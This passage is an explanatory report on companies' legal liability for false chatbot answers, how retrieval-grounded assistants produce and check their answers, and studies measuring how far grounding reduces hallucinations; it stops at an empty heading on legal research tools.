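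OpenAI won a defamation case in the US state of Georgia in May 2025. ChatGPT had given a journalist false information linking the radio host Mark Walters to embezzlement, which the journalist did not publish, according to the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator isn't liable for embezzlement hallucinations that journalist didn't publish*. Judge Tracie Cason found that OpenAI was not negligent, partly because ChatGPT had warned the journalist about its limits. The warnings therefore helped OpenAI more than the argument about general awareness had helped Google in Munich.

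Google also won a case in Frankfurt in September 2025. PPC Land reports that the court accepted in principle that a false AI Overview could be unlawful, but found that this one was not false.

None of these companies was answering a customer's question about its own policies, so the decisions don't contradict *Moffatt*, but they also do little to help companies predict how a court would treat such an answer. Lawyers outside Canada still have to reason from *Moffatt*. Durman, Manavhela and Maphupha (2026), in *An SA perspective on AI chatbots and corporate liability*, note that no reported South African case has addressed the question. They expect the company that deploys the chatbot to be liable, since South African law already covers negligent misrepresentation and prohibits misleading statements to consumers. They also warn that the risk may extend to AI systems run by outside service providers,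 so buying an assistant from a supplier may not protect a company from its customers' claims.

### False answers to staff

An employee who receives a false answer about benefits may be in a different legal position from a customer. In the United States, the Employee Retirement Income Security Act of 1974 (ERISA) governs most private employers' pension and health plans. Under ERISA, anyone with discretion over how a plan is run is a fiduciary and must act prudently and in its members' interests.

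The Supreme Court applied this duty to an employer's statements in *Varity Corp. v. Howe* (1996). Varity had moved loss-making businesses into a new subsidiary and persuaded employees to transfer by assuring them that their benefits would be secure, although it knew that the subsidiary was likely to fail. The subsidiary went into receivership in its second year, and the employees lost benefits. The Court held that Varity had acted as a fiduciary when it gave those assurances and had broken its duty by deceiving the employees. It also held that the employees could seek relief for themselves as well as for the plan.

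Varity lied deliberately, whereas an employer whose assistant misstates a benefits page does not. The employer could also cite US Department of Labor guidance that people who only explain members' rights, under rules others have made, are not fiduciaries. An assistant arguably does the same clerical work. But whoever runs the plan still has to choose and supervise the assistant prudently.

Deborah Kenseth phoned her health plan's customer service before an operation, and a representative told her that the plan would cover it. The plan later refused to pay. In *Kenseth v. Dean Health Plan* (2010), a federal appeals court held that the insurer could be in breach of its fiduciary duty if it issued an unclear document, invited members to phone with questions and did not tell them that the answers weren't binding or how to get a binding one. An employer that replaces its benefits helpline with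 a chatbot could create the same problem. The ruling suggests that the chatbot should state whether its answer is binding and, if not, where the employee can get a binding decision.

An employee might not be able to bring a claim like Moffatt's, because ERISA overrides many state-law claims that relate to a benefit plan. Mistakes about plan benefits can also be hard to put right, because the people who run an ERISA plan generally have to follow its written terms, whereas an employer can choose to honour a wrong answer about a desk chair.

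ERISA doesn't cover some things staff ask about, such as a chair allowance or short-term sick pay that an employer pays as ordinary wages from its general funds. Depending on how the employer funds the benefit, the injured employee in the IBM researchers' disability example might have to rely on state contract or misrepresentation law instead. The researchers' warning that a company may be liable for false statements about benefits is reasonable, but no reported decision appears to have applied ERISA or these state laws to an HR chatbot's answer.

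### Rules on assistants

California's Right to Human Customer Service Act (AB 1609) takes effect on 1 January 2027 and applies to companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million. When a customer asks for a person, the company must provide one within 15 minutes or arrange a call within one business day. The company must also disclose clearly that its chatbot is artificial, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *California To Chatbot-Weary Customers* (2026). Local prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for a first violation and more for later ones.

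Software suppliers are already adapting. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that Salesforce, Zendesk and Genesys are building features for handing conversations to a person into their products, and that Zendesk no longer charges for conversations a person finishes.

These provisions cover disclosure and access to a person, not the accuracy of the chatbot's answers. They may prevent some losses, because a customer who doubts an answer can ask someone before paying. But the Act concerns customer service, so it would not stop an employer from closing its HR phone line, as IBM did.

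The Dutch consumer regulator and data protection authority addressed accuracy more directly in October 2025. They told companies that chatbots must not give false or misleading information, and that customers must know when they are dealing with a chatbot and be able to reach a person. This was guidance on how the regulators interpreted companies' existing duties.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of carelessness. It covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It compensates people for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data, but not for purely financial loss, so a passenger who paid too much because of a chatbot's answer could not use it to recover the difference. It could cover a wrong answer about how to operate a machine if somebody was hurt, but the injured person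 would still have to prove that the software was defective and caused the injury.

### Does grounding lower liability?

Grounding can help a company most simply by reducing the number of false answers, and so the number of disputes, whatever the legal test. Someone who sues over misinformation usually has to show that it was false or misleading, and most correct and complete answers cause no loss.

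When a grounded assistant still gives a false answer, the grounding may help to show that the company took reasonable care. In *Moffatt*, Air Canada gave the tribunal no evidence of any precautions. A company in its position could now produce the policy page that its assistant had to use, the results of tests before launch and records of regular checks. With such evidence, Rivers would have had to decide whether the precautions were good enough. He might still have found against Air Canada, because the chatbot contradicted the page it linked to and a basic comparison would have shown this.

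The Hangzhou ruling comes closest to supporting this argument. The court accepted common technical measures for improving accuracy, together with warnings, as reasonable care. Retrieval is one such measure, so the reasoning could help a company with a grounded assistant. But the harm was slight, and the app was general-purpose. A court might expect more from an employer that answers questions about its own health plan, because the employer controls the documents and knows that staff will make decisions based on the answers.

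Grounding can also count against a company. The Munich court distinguished AI Overviews from ordinary search results partly because Google could compare each overview with the pages behind it. Google had not made that comparison even after the publishers complained, and had not shown that it had reviewed the claims at all. The comparison is easier for a company assistant, because it draws on a limited set of documents that the company wrote. If the correct rule was in the prompt and the assistant contradicted it, the company will find it hard to argue that nobody could have caught the error. Supplying the document is therefore weak evidence of care unless the company also checks the answers against it.

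A record of sources can help or hurt the company. Moffatt had a screenshot, so there was no real dispute about what the chatbot had written. Many customers won't keep one, but a company that stores each answer with the passages behind it can establish what happened. The same record might show that the assistant ignored the right passage, or that the company had known for months that a page was out of date. Even then, the company could use the record to find other customers who received the same wrong answer and correct it before they lost money.

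A company's care matters less where the law doesn't require fault. The Munich court could order Google to stop without finding it at fault. If an assistant's promise becomes part of a contract, the company generally has to keep it, however carefully it built the system. The Hangzhou court declined to treat the app's offer of compensation as binding, but its judge left open the possibility of a different result in other circumstances.

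A faithful answer can also create liability. Suppose the chair allowance had fallen from $400 to $250 but the assistant quoted last year's page. An employee who relied on that answer and bought a $400 chair would have to pay $150 of the price. Under Rivers's reasoning, the company would be responsible for both the obsolete page and the assistant that repeated it. An answer that gives the right amount but omits the 60-day limit for claims may also be misleading. A company that wants to reduce its liability therefore has to keep its documents up to date as well as ground the assistant in them.

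Citations have so far been a poor defence. Air Canada's reply linked to the correct policy and Google's overviews linked to their sources, but neither Rivers nor the Munich judges thought the links made the user responsible for checking. Bloomberg's system, which highlights the exact words behind each part of an answer, would give a company a better argument, though no court has yet ruled on an assistant that shows its evidence so plainly. If an employee could see the 60-day limit beside the answer and ignored it, a court might find that relying on the answer alone was unreasonable.

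## How does a grounded assistant produce an answer?

An employee asks an HR assistant "Can I claim a chair?", gets an answer, and then asks "And if I work part-time?" The company has thousands of pages of policy, but the answers to these two questions depend on three short passages. The passages and numbers in this example are illustrative.

| Passage | Text |
|---|---|
| Home working | Staff who work from home may claim up to $400 towards a desk chair. They must claim within 60 days of buying it. |
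| Part-time staff | Staff who work fewer than 20 hours a week may claim half of each home-working allowance. |
| Office furniture | Staff who need a new chair at an office desk should ask Facilities. They may not claim for one they buy themselves. |

The first question could be about a chair at home or in the office, so a good reply covers both. The follow-up is harder because it doesn't mention a chair and the answer needs two passages, one with the $400 limit and one that halves it.

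### Preparing the documents

Before anyone asks a question, the system splits the documents into passages. For their test conversations, Katsis and colleagues used passages of 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), each overlapping the next by 100. The overlap keeps most sentences near a boundary whole in at least one passage, but splitting at a fixed length can still put the $400 limit and the 60-day deadline in different passages.

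*A Systematic Investigation of Document Chunking Strategies and Embedding Sensitivity* (2026) compared 36 ways of splitting documents in six subject areas. Splitting by a document's structure often worked better than splitting at fixed lengths. *H-RAG at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) searches three-sentence pieces, then supplies the five larger passages that contain the best matches. A short piece is easier to match to a specific question, and the larger passage is more likely to include the deadline.

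The system then builds an index. For keyword search, the index lists the passages that contain each word, like the index of a book. For embedding search, a small model converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The system has to repeat this work only when a page changes.

### Rewriting the follow-up

Before the search, a model rewrites the follow-up "And if I work part-time?" as a standalone question, such as "Can part-time staff claim the cost of a desk chair for working from home?"

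Katsis and colleagues also tried searching with the whole conversation, but this often returned the same passages turn after turn. Compared with using the last message alone, rewriting raised the average share of relevant passages in the top five results from 20% to 25% for keyword search, from 30% to 37% for embedding search, and from 49% to 52% for Elser, a learned method that matches related words as well as exact ones.

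Rewriting can also lose information. If the rewritten question leaves out "for working from home", the office passage becomes as good a match as the home-working one. The system should therefore keep the original conversation for later steps.

### Searching by words and by meaning

The standard formula for keyword search is BM25, which scores a passage d for a question q by adding up a value for each word t in the question:

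score(q, d) = Σ IDF(t) × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × L/L̄))

Here f is the number of times the word appears in the passage, L is the passage's length and L̄ is the average length. The constants k and b, often set to about 1.2 and 0.75, limit how much repetition helps and how much long passages lose. IDF gives rare words more weight. If N is the number of passages and n is the number that contain the word, a common version is:

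IDF(t) = ln(1 + (N − n + 0.5)/(n + 0.5))

In a collection of 10,000 passages, "chair" might appear in 20 and "claim" in 2,000. Their weights would be about 6.2 and 1.6, so a match on "chair" counts for nearly four times as much as a match on "claim". This raises the score of the home-working passage, but also that of the office passage. The part-time passage gains nothing because it doesn't contain "chair".

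Embedding search can find passages that use different words. It usually compares the question's embedding, u, with a passage's embedding, v, by the cosine of the angle between them, as Singh, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures*:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. The bottom line divides by the lengths of the two vectors, so only their directions matter. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. If the rewritten question is (3, 4) and the home-working passage is (4, 3), their similarity is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3)/(5 × 5) = 0.96. A part-time passage at (5, 12) scores 63/65, or 0.97, and an office passage at (1, 0) scores 3/5, or 0.60. The search would return the home-working and part-time passages, which the answer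 needs.

Neither keyword search nor embedding search is always better. Keyword search did worst in the tests by Katsis and colleagues, where the system searched once per question. In *Is Grep All You Need?*, Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026) let models choose their own search terms and search repeatedly to answer 116 questions about long past conversations. When the results went straight into the prompt, exact text matching beat embedding search by 2 to 23 percentage points in all ten combinations of model and software. When the software saved the results to a file that the model had to open, embedding search won in five of the ten. The choice of software also affected scores. Claude Opus 4.6 with text matching scored 93.1% in one program and 76.7% in another.

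Many systems run both searches and merge the results. A common method scores each passage by its position in the two lists, which avoids comparing BM25 scores with cosine similarities.

### Reranking

The first search has to be fast because it covers the whole collection. A slower model can then compare the question with each of the best candidates directly and put them in a better order.

*uva-irlab-conv at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (Lupart, Mekonnen and colleagues, 2026) describes a full pipeline of this kind, built for a competition based on IBM's MTRAG conversations. The pipeline retrieves 1,000 passages for the rewritten question. One model scores each passage individually and keeps 20. GPT-4.1 then compares those 20 with each other, using the whole conversation, and keeps ten. The top five go to the model that writes the answer.

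The first reranking step raised the quality of the top five results from 0.484 to 0.548 on a scale from 0 to 1. The second step left that score unchanged but improved the choice of first result from 0.512 to 0.533. A company that supplies five passages could reasonably skip the second step, since the order of the passages matters less than which ones are included.

### Writing the answer

The system now combines the instructions, the conversation, the question and the selected passages into a prompt. For the chair question, the instructions might tell the model to answer only from the passages, cite the passage that supports each claim, ask for any missing detail that would change the answer, and say when the passages don't contain an answer. Katsis and colleagues supplied five passages because five covered considerably more of the relevant text than three and were still manageable.

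The model defines a probability distribution over possible answers. If a is an answer made up of tokens a₁, a₂ and so on, q is the question, h is the conversation and D is the set of documents supplied, then:

p(a | q, h, D) = Π p(aₜ | a₁, …, aₜ₋₁, q, h, D)

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and each token's probability depends on everything before it. The prompt also includes the instructions, which can be counted as part of h.

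Without documents, the model might give "$200" a probability of 5% after the words "you can claim up to", with the rest spread over other plausible sums. With the home-working and part-time passages in the prompt, the probability might rise to 95%. The other 5% doesn't disappear. At each step the model calculates a score z for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities:

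p(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

The model uses an exponential to turn each token's score into a probability. An exponential is never zero, so every token keeps some probability, including those that would begin an invented rule. The documents change the scores but don't rule out any token. An instruction to use only the passages also makes unsupported text less likely, but still possible.

A developer can make the model always choose the most probable token, but that only removes the randomness. If the model gives "$400" the highest probability despite the part-time rule, it will produce the same wrong answer every time.

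### Citing and checking

The model can cite a source for each claim as it writes, but it generates citations the same way as the rest of the answer, so they can be wrong too. A citation can also be too vague to help, such as a link to an 80-page handbook in which the employee still has to find the relevant sentence. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026) tested systems on questions about 800 PDF files, including HR documents. Google's file search with Gemini 3 Pro scored 94 out of 100 for citing the right documents but only 70 for citing the right pages.

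A separate check can catch some of these errors before the employee receives the answer. A model splits the draft into individual claims and compares each with the passages. Suppose the draft contains three claims: part-time staff who work fewer than 20 hours a week can get up to $200, the deadline is 60 days, and the money will arrive with their next salary. The passages support the deadline but contain nothing about when the company pays, so the system should delete the last claim or have the model write a new draft.

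The $200 claim is harder to check because neither passage contains that figure. The checker has to combine the two passages and halve $400. A checker that compared the claim with one passage at a time would reject it. Bloomberg's check on quotations avoids part of this problem, but a conclusion drawn from an exact quotation can still be wrong.

Some systems choose between several drafts. *RaguTeam at SemEval-2026 Task 8* (2026) collected answers from seven models, using two prompts, and had a small model pick the best answer to each question. The system came first out of 26 in a part of the competition where the organisers supplied the right passages, with a combined score of 0.78 against 0.64 for the best baseline. A company that copied it would pay for up to 14 drafts per question.

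Checks in commercial systems may be much simpler. Yelp's *The Evolution of Support* (2026) lists checks for safety, valid links and length in its customer support assistant, none of which would catch a wrong dollar amount.

### Answer, ask, abstain or hand over

The employee hasn't said how many hours they work. The assistant can ask, or it can give both answers: up to $200 if they work fewer than 20 hours a week, and up to $400 otherwise. Giving both is better here because it saves a turn and there are only two cases, but with ten cases the assistant should ask.

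If the employee asks whether contractors can claim, the assistant should abstain, because none of the passages mentions them. If the employee says that Payroll has rejected a claim, the assistant should transfer them to a person who can look up the claim, and pass on the conversation and the passages so that the employee doesn't have to start again.

Good search alone doesn't produce this behaviour. Lupart and colleagues ranked second of 38 teams in search but 20th of 29 when they had to answer from their own search results. They attribute the lower rank mainly to the fact that their system had no explicit step for handling questions the documents couldn't answer.

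### How errors combine

An assistant can fail at any step, and the success rates multiply. If the search finds the right passage 60% of the time, and the model then uses it correctly 90% of the time, the assistant answers 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of questions correctly from the retrieved passage. A model that always used the passage correctly would raise this only to 60%. Improving the search to 80% with the original model would raise it to 72%.

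The part-time question needs two passages. If the search finds each one 60% of the time, independently, it finds both 36% of the time, and the assistant answers correctly about 32% of the time. Searches for related passages are rarely independent, so the real figure could be higher, but questions that combine rules are still harder than questions about a single rule.

After a failed search, the assistant can still answer correctly by guessing or by finding the same rule on another page, or it may abstain. The later steps determine whether it invents a rule or says "I don't know".

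Grounded assistants make errors both in searching for information and in using what they find. *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* sorted 3,273 failures by models that ran their own searches. In 36% the model ended up with the wrong document, in 23% it had the right document but the wrong page, and in 29% it had the right page but gave a wrong answer. In the other 13% it declined to answer. With stronger models, a larger share of the errors came from misusing the right page.

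Lupart and colleagues found that better search results correlated with better answers, at 0.41 and 0.48 on two measures of answer quality. The correlation with faithfulness was only 0.08, which makes sense because a model can faithfully repeat the wrong passage.

### Putting the whole manual in the prompt

A company with a small collection can skip the search and give the model all of its documents. Hamilton, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy*, using the manuals for three factory machines, 162 questions and two small OpenAI models.

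| | Whole manuals | Embedding search |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 73.1% | 65.4% |
| Average input per question | 247,754 tokens | 8,399 tokens |
| Average cost per question | $0.118 | $0.0045 |
| Average time | 4.7 seconds | 5.4 seconds |

The whole manuals cost 26 times as much, and the difference in time was not statistically significant. Hamilton and colleagues stress the burden on small firms, but the extra cost was only about $1.50 per additional correct answer. That is cheap if a wrong answer could injure somebody, or lead to a refund and a tribunal case for a company. The costs are also based on the full price for input tokens. Many suppliers charge less for text repeated from one prompt to the next, which would narrow the gap.

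Putting all the documents in the prompt doesn't always work better than having the model search them. In *Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data*, Choubey, Peng and colleagues (2025) gave models all the records for one product of an invented software company. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 77 out of 100, against 42 when it had to search the same records. Llama 3.1 405B, an older model, scored 18 with everything in the prompt and 35 with search. On the banking support tasks in *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026), the best models completed only about 12% with the whole knowledge base in the prompt, roughly half the best result with search.

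A company's documents may also be too long to fit in a prompt. The models that Hamilton and colleagues used accept up to 400,000 tokens, but the 800 PDF files in *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* contain 12.2 million. A large company could still use a long prompt by first picking the right handbook and then including all of it.

### Letting the model search

The system can give the model a search tool and let it write its own queries, instead of running one fixed search. In the chair example, the model might search for "chair", find the home-working allowance, and then search for "part-time allowance". This method suits questions where the first passage contains the words needed to find the second.

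The benefit of letting a model run its own searches varies widely between models. In *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?*, Gemini 3 Pro answered 82.2% of questions correctly when it ran its own keyword searches and 78.6% with Google's fixed file search, a difference small enough to be due to chance. GPT-5 improved from 49.6% with OpenAI's file search to 77.7% with its own searches, but Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 71.8% with Google's file search to 58.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 10 points lower when it could write its own code to process the whole collection than when it used a simple search tool, and the code-writing test cost $850.

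Time is a bigger problem for a live conversation. In *Beyond Semantic Similarity*, Esfandiarpoor, Osmulski and colleagues (2026) found that model-directed search took 107 seconds per question on average, compared with 0.67 seconds for a standard search, and used about 764,000 input tokens. Their best system improved the ranking of results by 4.9 points out of 100 on business documents and by 12.5 on harder reasoning questions. They measured only the ranking, not the answers.

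Few employees would wait almost two minutes for an answer about a chair. A sensible design would run an ordinary search first and use the slower method only if that fails to answer the question, much as Hamilton and colleagues suggest for long prompts.

### Using approved answers

For some questions, a company may prefer a prewritten reply to one generated by a model. Yelp's assistant uses retrieved articles to answer general questions but shows a fixed reply when customers ask about cancellations or reviews, because of the financial and legal risk. Bank of America's assistant, Erica, picks every response from a predefined set and doesn't use a large language model, according to the bank's *Get the answers you need*. An executive told American Banker, in *How Bank of America's Erica does the work of 11,000 people*, that a large language model would be "overkill" for short questions with clear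 purposes.

The system can match a new question to an answer by comparing the question's embedding with those of stored questions and using the stored answer if the similarity is above a threshold. A low threshold produces wrong matches, and a high one misses questions that differ only in wording. "Can I claim a chair?" and "Can I claim a chair if I work part-time?" are very similar, but the answer to the first would mislead a part-time employee.

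Singh and colleagues at Apple propose having a model check borderline matches in the background, so that an approved answer is available the next time somebody asks. In simulations that assumed a perfect checker, this raised the share of questions that received approved answers by up to 3.9 times. In a separate test, Claude Opus 4.5 agreed with human reviewers on 99 of 100 borderline pairs.

The system in *Conversational Query Engine for Mixed-Modality Heterogeneous Enterprise Data Sources* (2026) checks each match before it replies with a stored answer. In a test, it found 47 of 54 expected matches and made no wrong matches among 146 questions that should have had none. This is encouraging, but with only 146 such questions, a true error rate of 2% is still plausible. Stored answers took 0.4 seconds instead of 3.4.

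The Mack Institute's *Reimagining Customer Service Journeys with LLMs* notes that companies may prefer to keep a human operator in charge of high-risk or heavily regulated tasks. A model can still find the relevant passages for the operator.

### What the operator gains besides accuracy

A company can update a policy without retraining the assistant. If the chair allowance falls from $400 to $300, the company has to index the new page and remove the old one, along with any stored answers based on the old one. Otherwise the assistant may continue to quote $400.

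Grounding also lets a company control who can get which information. If only HR managers may open the severance policy, the search must exclude it from everyone else's results before the system assembles the prompt. Telling the model to keep the policy secret only makes disclosure less likely. Fine-tuning offers no similar filter, since every employee would use the same model weights.

Keeping the rewritten question and the passages behind each answer helps the company fix errors as well as handle legal disputes. If the part-time passage never reached the model, the company needs to improve its search. If the model received the passage and the assistant still answered $400, the fault is in generation or checking.

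## How much does grounding reduce false answers?

In three experiments, a model answered the same questions with and without access to documents. Access to documents reduced false or unacceptable answers by about 40% to 90%. The range is wide partly because documents help more with some questions than others, and partly because researchers count false answers differently.

### Measuring faithfulness

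The usual faithfulness score is a fraction:

faithfulness = claims that the documents support / all claims in the answer

Suppose an employee asks about the chair allowance. The assistant replies that staff who work from home can claim it, that the limit is $400, that they must claim within 60 days and that their manager has to approve the purchase. The home-working page supports the first three statements but doesn't mention managers, so the answer scores 3/4, or 0.75.

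The score gives every claim the same weight. An answer that got only the limit wrong would also score 0.75, although that mistake could cost the employee money. An assistant can raise its score by padding its answer. Four more supported claims would raise the score to 7/8, or 0.875, even though the answer would still contain the invented approval rule.

A stricter method counts an answer as faithful only if the documents support every claim, so the chair answer fails. The choice of method matters a great deal for long answers. If each claim has a 95% chance of being supported, independently of the others, the documents will fully support 81% of four-claim answers but only 60% of ten-claim answers.

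Under either method, an answer can get a perfect score even if it leaves out the deadline or repeats last year's limit. In *Unjamming Deferrals*, Farinas, Garcia and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between support and correctness in an assistant that answers university students' questions about postponing exams. Three people rated its answers to 43 questions from 0 to 2. The answers averaged 1.63 for support in the documents and 1.24 for correctness. On questions about the deferral policy itself, they got full marks for support but 1.37 for correctness.

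### Model judges

Checking claims by hand is slow. In *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), a test of long answers with citations, two postgraduates needed about ten hours to check about 120 claims from ten answers. Most researchers therefore use a model judge to decide whether the documents support an answer, then compare a sample of its decisions with people's.

Simple agreement can flatter a judge. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), which describes a set of Google benchmarks, compares possible judges with human ratings of 320 answers. People rated 79% of the answers as grounded, so a judge that approved everything would agree with them 79% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

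κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A judge that approves everything scores 0, and a judge that always agrees with people scores 1.

In *Wnuan*, Shi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested models on questions about one company's internal documents. The table also includes their panel of judges. The kappas for FACTS are calculated from its published figures.

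| Judge | What it decided | Agreement with people | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues, panel of models | Is the answer at least partly correct? | 90.5% | 0.80 |
| Fan and colleagues | Does the cited source support the claim? | 87.9% | Not reported |
| *The FACTS Leaderboard*, Gemini 2.5 Flash | Does the document support the whole answer? | 75.9% | 0.31 |
| *The FACTS Leaderboard*, GPT-5 | Does the document support the whole answer? | 71.6% | 0.32 |
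| Farinas and colleagues, GPT-5.4 | How well supported is the answer, from 0 to 2? | 72% | 0.40 |
| Farinas and colleagues, GPT-5.4 | How correct is the answer, from 0 to 2? | 42% | 0.14 |

The panel with the highest agreement could compare each answer with a reference answer. It labelled answers correct, partly correct or incorrect, and its agreement was 90.5% when the first two labels were combined. It matched the company's expert on only 103 of 147 answers (70%) when all three were kept separate. It also missed about a third of the answers in which the expert found unsupported facts. In the FACTS sample, GPT-5 caught 46 of the 68 ungrounded answers but also rejected 69 of the 252 grounded ones.

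Human raters also disagree, especially about correctness. The exam assistant's three raters gave the same score for support 90% of the time, but for correctness only 56% of the time.

A judge can also understate the difference between two versions of a system. Farinas and colleagues had deployed a compressed version of a small model to save money. When they switched to the full version, the human raters' average correctness score rose from 1.24 to 1.43, while the judge's score rose much less. A university that relied on the judge alone would have underestimated how much accuracy it lost by using the compressed version.

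### The same model with and without documents

Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021) ran an early experiment of this kind at Facebook, reported in *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*. They trained versions of BART-Large, a model with about 400 million parameters, with and without a search of Wikipedia. Researchers from the lab then rated 100 replies from each version, in conversations on topics that did not appear in the training conversations.

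Without retrieval, 68.2% of replies contained something false. One reply stated that the French footballer Thierry Henry was born in 1931 and played for England's youth teams. With retrieval, the share fell to between 7.9% and 21.5%, depending on the design. More documents didn't always help. The best version's rate rose from 7.9% with five documents to 19.8% with 25.

These are large differences, but the raters saw a retrieved document next to each reply that had one, so they could probably tell which replies came from the version without retrieval. The model was also tiny by current standards, and it was chatting about hobbies and celebrities rather than explaining a company's rules.

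The *Wnuan* test is closer to what a company assistant does. Shi and colleagues asked an open model, Qwen3-32B, 707 questions about a company's policies, technical standards and procedures. The share of acceptable answers, meaning correct or partly correct, rose from 52.8% without documents to 73.0% with five retrieved passages. Retrieval made 198 unacceptable answers acceptable and 55 acceptable answers unacceptable. Overall, the share of unacceptable answers fell by 43%, from 47.2% to 27.0%.

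The model did surprisingly well without the documents, given that they were private. But some questions tested general knowledge of the industry, and partly correct answers counted as acceptable. The judges found unsupported facts in 66% of the answers it gave without documents, so many of the acceptable answers must have included invented facts.

Most of the benefit depended on what the search retrieved. The share of acceptable answers rose by 35.8 percentage points for the 433 questions where at least one retrieved passage came from the right area of the business, but fell by 4.4 points for the other 274. A passage from the right area may not contain the answer, and the second group of questions may have been harder, but the difference suggests that irrelevant passages can make answers somewhat worse.

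Shi and colleagues also trained the same model on more than 220,000 questions and answers made from the company's documents. Without retrieval, the trained model gave acceptable answers to 91.5% of the test questions, far more than the untrained model did with retrieval. Adding retrieved passages lowered its score to 81.8%. Training can therefore beat a mediocre search, but the training questions came from the same documents as the test questions and often closely resembled them. The experiment also didn't test what happens when a policy changes.

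In *ENTLORE*, Zheng, Wu and Liu (2026) asked eight models 907 questions about 2,341 anonymised company documents. The table gives the average share of correct answers.

| Where the answer is | No documents | Embedding search | Keyword search | Right documents identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated in one document | 0.6% | 46.1% | 62.4% | 87.4% |
| Spread over several documents | 0.0% | 32.5% | 51.4% | 93.8% |
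| Not stated, but possible to infer | 7.9% | 18.9% | 34.0% | 69.6% |

In the last group, one report might mention that an engineer worked on a module and others might show that the module belongs to a project. The model has to infer that the engineer worked on the project.

Without documents, a model can answer almost no questions about private facts like these, so nearly every correct answer comes from grounding. The small test of an invented workspace by Gupta and colleagues had a similar result once the unanswerable questions were excluded. Neither result measures how many false answers grounding prevented, because a model that scores 0% may have invented every answer or declined every question.

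The two systems that did best on the inference questions were keyword search, which got 34% of them right, and a system that first built a map of the people, projects and departments in the documents, which got 36%. Of the answers that scored zero, 53% with keyword search were statements that the documents didn't contain the fact, compared with only 6% with the map. The map system therefore probably produced far more false answers, even though it was slightly more accurate.

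*HalluHard* measures false claims directly, although its 950 conversations concern law, medicine, research and programming, not companies. Each model had to cite a source for its factual claims. The judge looked for each source and checked whether it supported the claim, except in programming. About 60% of Claude Opus 4.5's output failed without web search and about 30% with it. Some of this improvement comes from the citations, because a model that can search doesn't have to recall them from memory. Even with search, models often cited a real source for something it didn't contain.

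*Chunking, Retrieval, and Re-ranking* (Maharjan and Yadav, 2026) reports the smallest comparison, and its results need the most care. It tested a 7-billion-parameter model on ten questions about US public health policy guidance. The reported average faithfulness was 0.35 without documents, 0.62 with a basic search and 0.80 with reranking. However, the ten individual scores for reranking average only 0.70, and reranking made three of the ten answers less faithful. The score without documents is also hard to interpret, because one correct definition of obesity counted as a hallucination for not following guidance the model had never received.

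Outdated facts are a simpler case. In an example from *Enhancing LLMs with Context-Specific Knowledge for Mitigating Misinformation in SMEs* (2026), a model without documents gave small businesses a wrong or obsolete contact for reporting cyber attacks. With retrieval, it gave the Australian Cyber Security Centre's current hotline number.

### FACTS Grounding and the Vectara leaderboard

Developers often cite two public rankings as evidence that their models answer only from the documents provided. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced one of them, FACTS Grounding. It gives a model a document of up to 32,000 tokens, a request that calls for a long answer, and an instruction to use only the document. The documents cover finance, technology, retail, medicine and law. An answer passes only if the document supports every claim that needs support. The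 judges also fail vague answers that avoid the request, such as a reply that a company's revenue fell because it "faced challenges".

Google DeepMind (2025) announced the second version in December 2025. It uses the same prompts as the first but new judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, so scores from the two versions aren't comparable. At launch, GPT-5 scored 69.6% and Gemini 3 Pro 69.0%, according to Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy*. Both models predate GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4.

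These models' 31% failure rate includes answers that failed because they were too vague, so it is not the share of answers in which the models invented something. The judges are also stricter than people. In the sample of 320 answers, they approved 70% on average, while people approved 79%.

Vectara, a company that sells retrieval software, uses its own detection model to rank models by how often they add unsupported information when they summarise a document. It has replaced the original documents with a larger and harder set, so the low rates that developers quoted from the old version no longer apply. In a May 2026 snapshot reproduced by CodingFleet, the rate was 9.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 10.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7. The small Haiku had a lower rate than the much larger Opus, so a company can't assume that the most capable model will add the least unsupported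 information.

Automatic detectors also make mistakes. In response, researchers working with Vectara developed FaithJudge, a model judge that receives examples of hallucinations labelled by people. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) describes FaithJudge and uses it to rank models on question answering and summaries.

FACTS Grounding and the Vectara leaderboard can't show how much grounding reduces false answers, because they give every model the document every time. Removing the document wouldn't produce a sensible comparison either. For example, nobody could answer the FACTS question "What did the first circuit conclude?" without knowing which legal dispute the document describes. Both rankings also supply the right document, so they don't measure errors caused by a failed search.

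*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) avoids judges altogether by generating documents from a set of known facts, so that a program can mark the answers. Every model tested invented some answers even in the best conditions, and the rate rose steeply as the documents got longer. Unreliable judges therefore don't account for all the errors in the other rankings.

### Legal research tools

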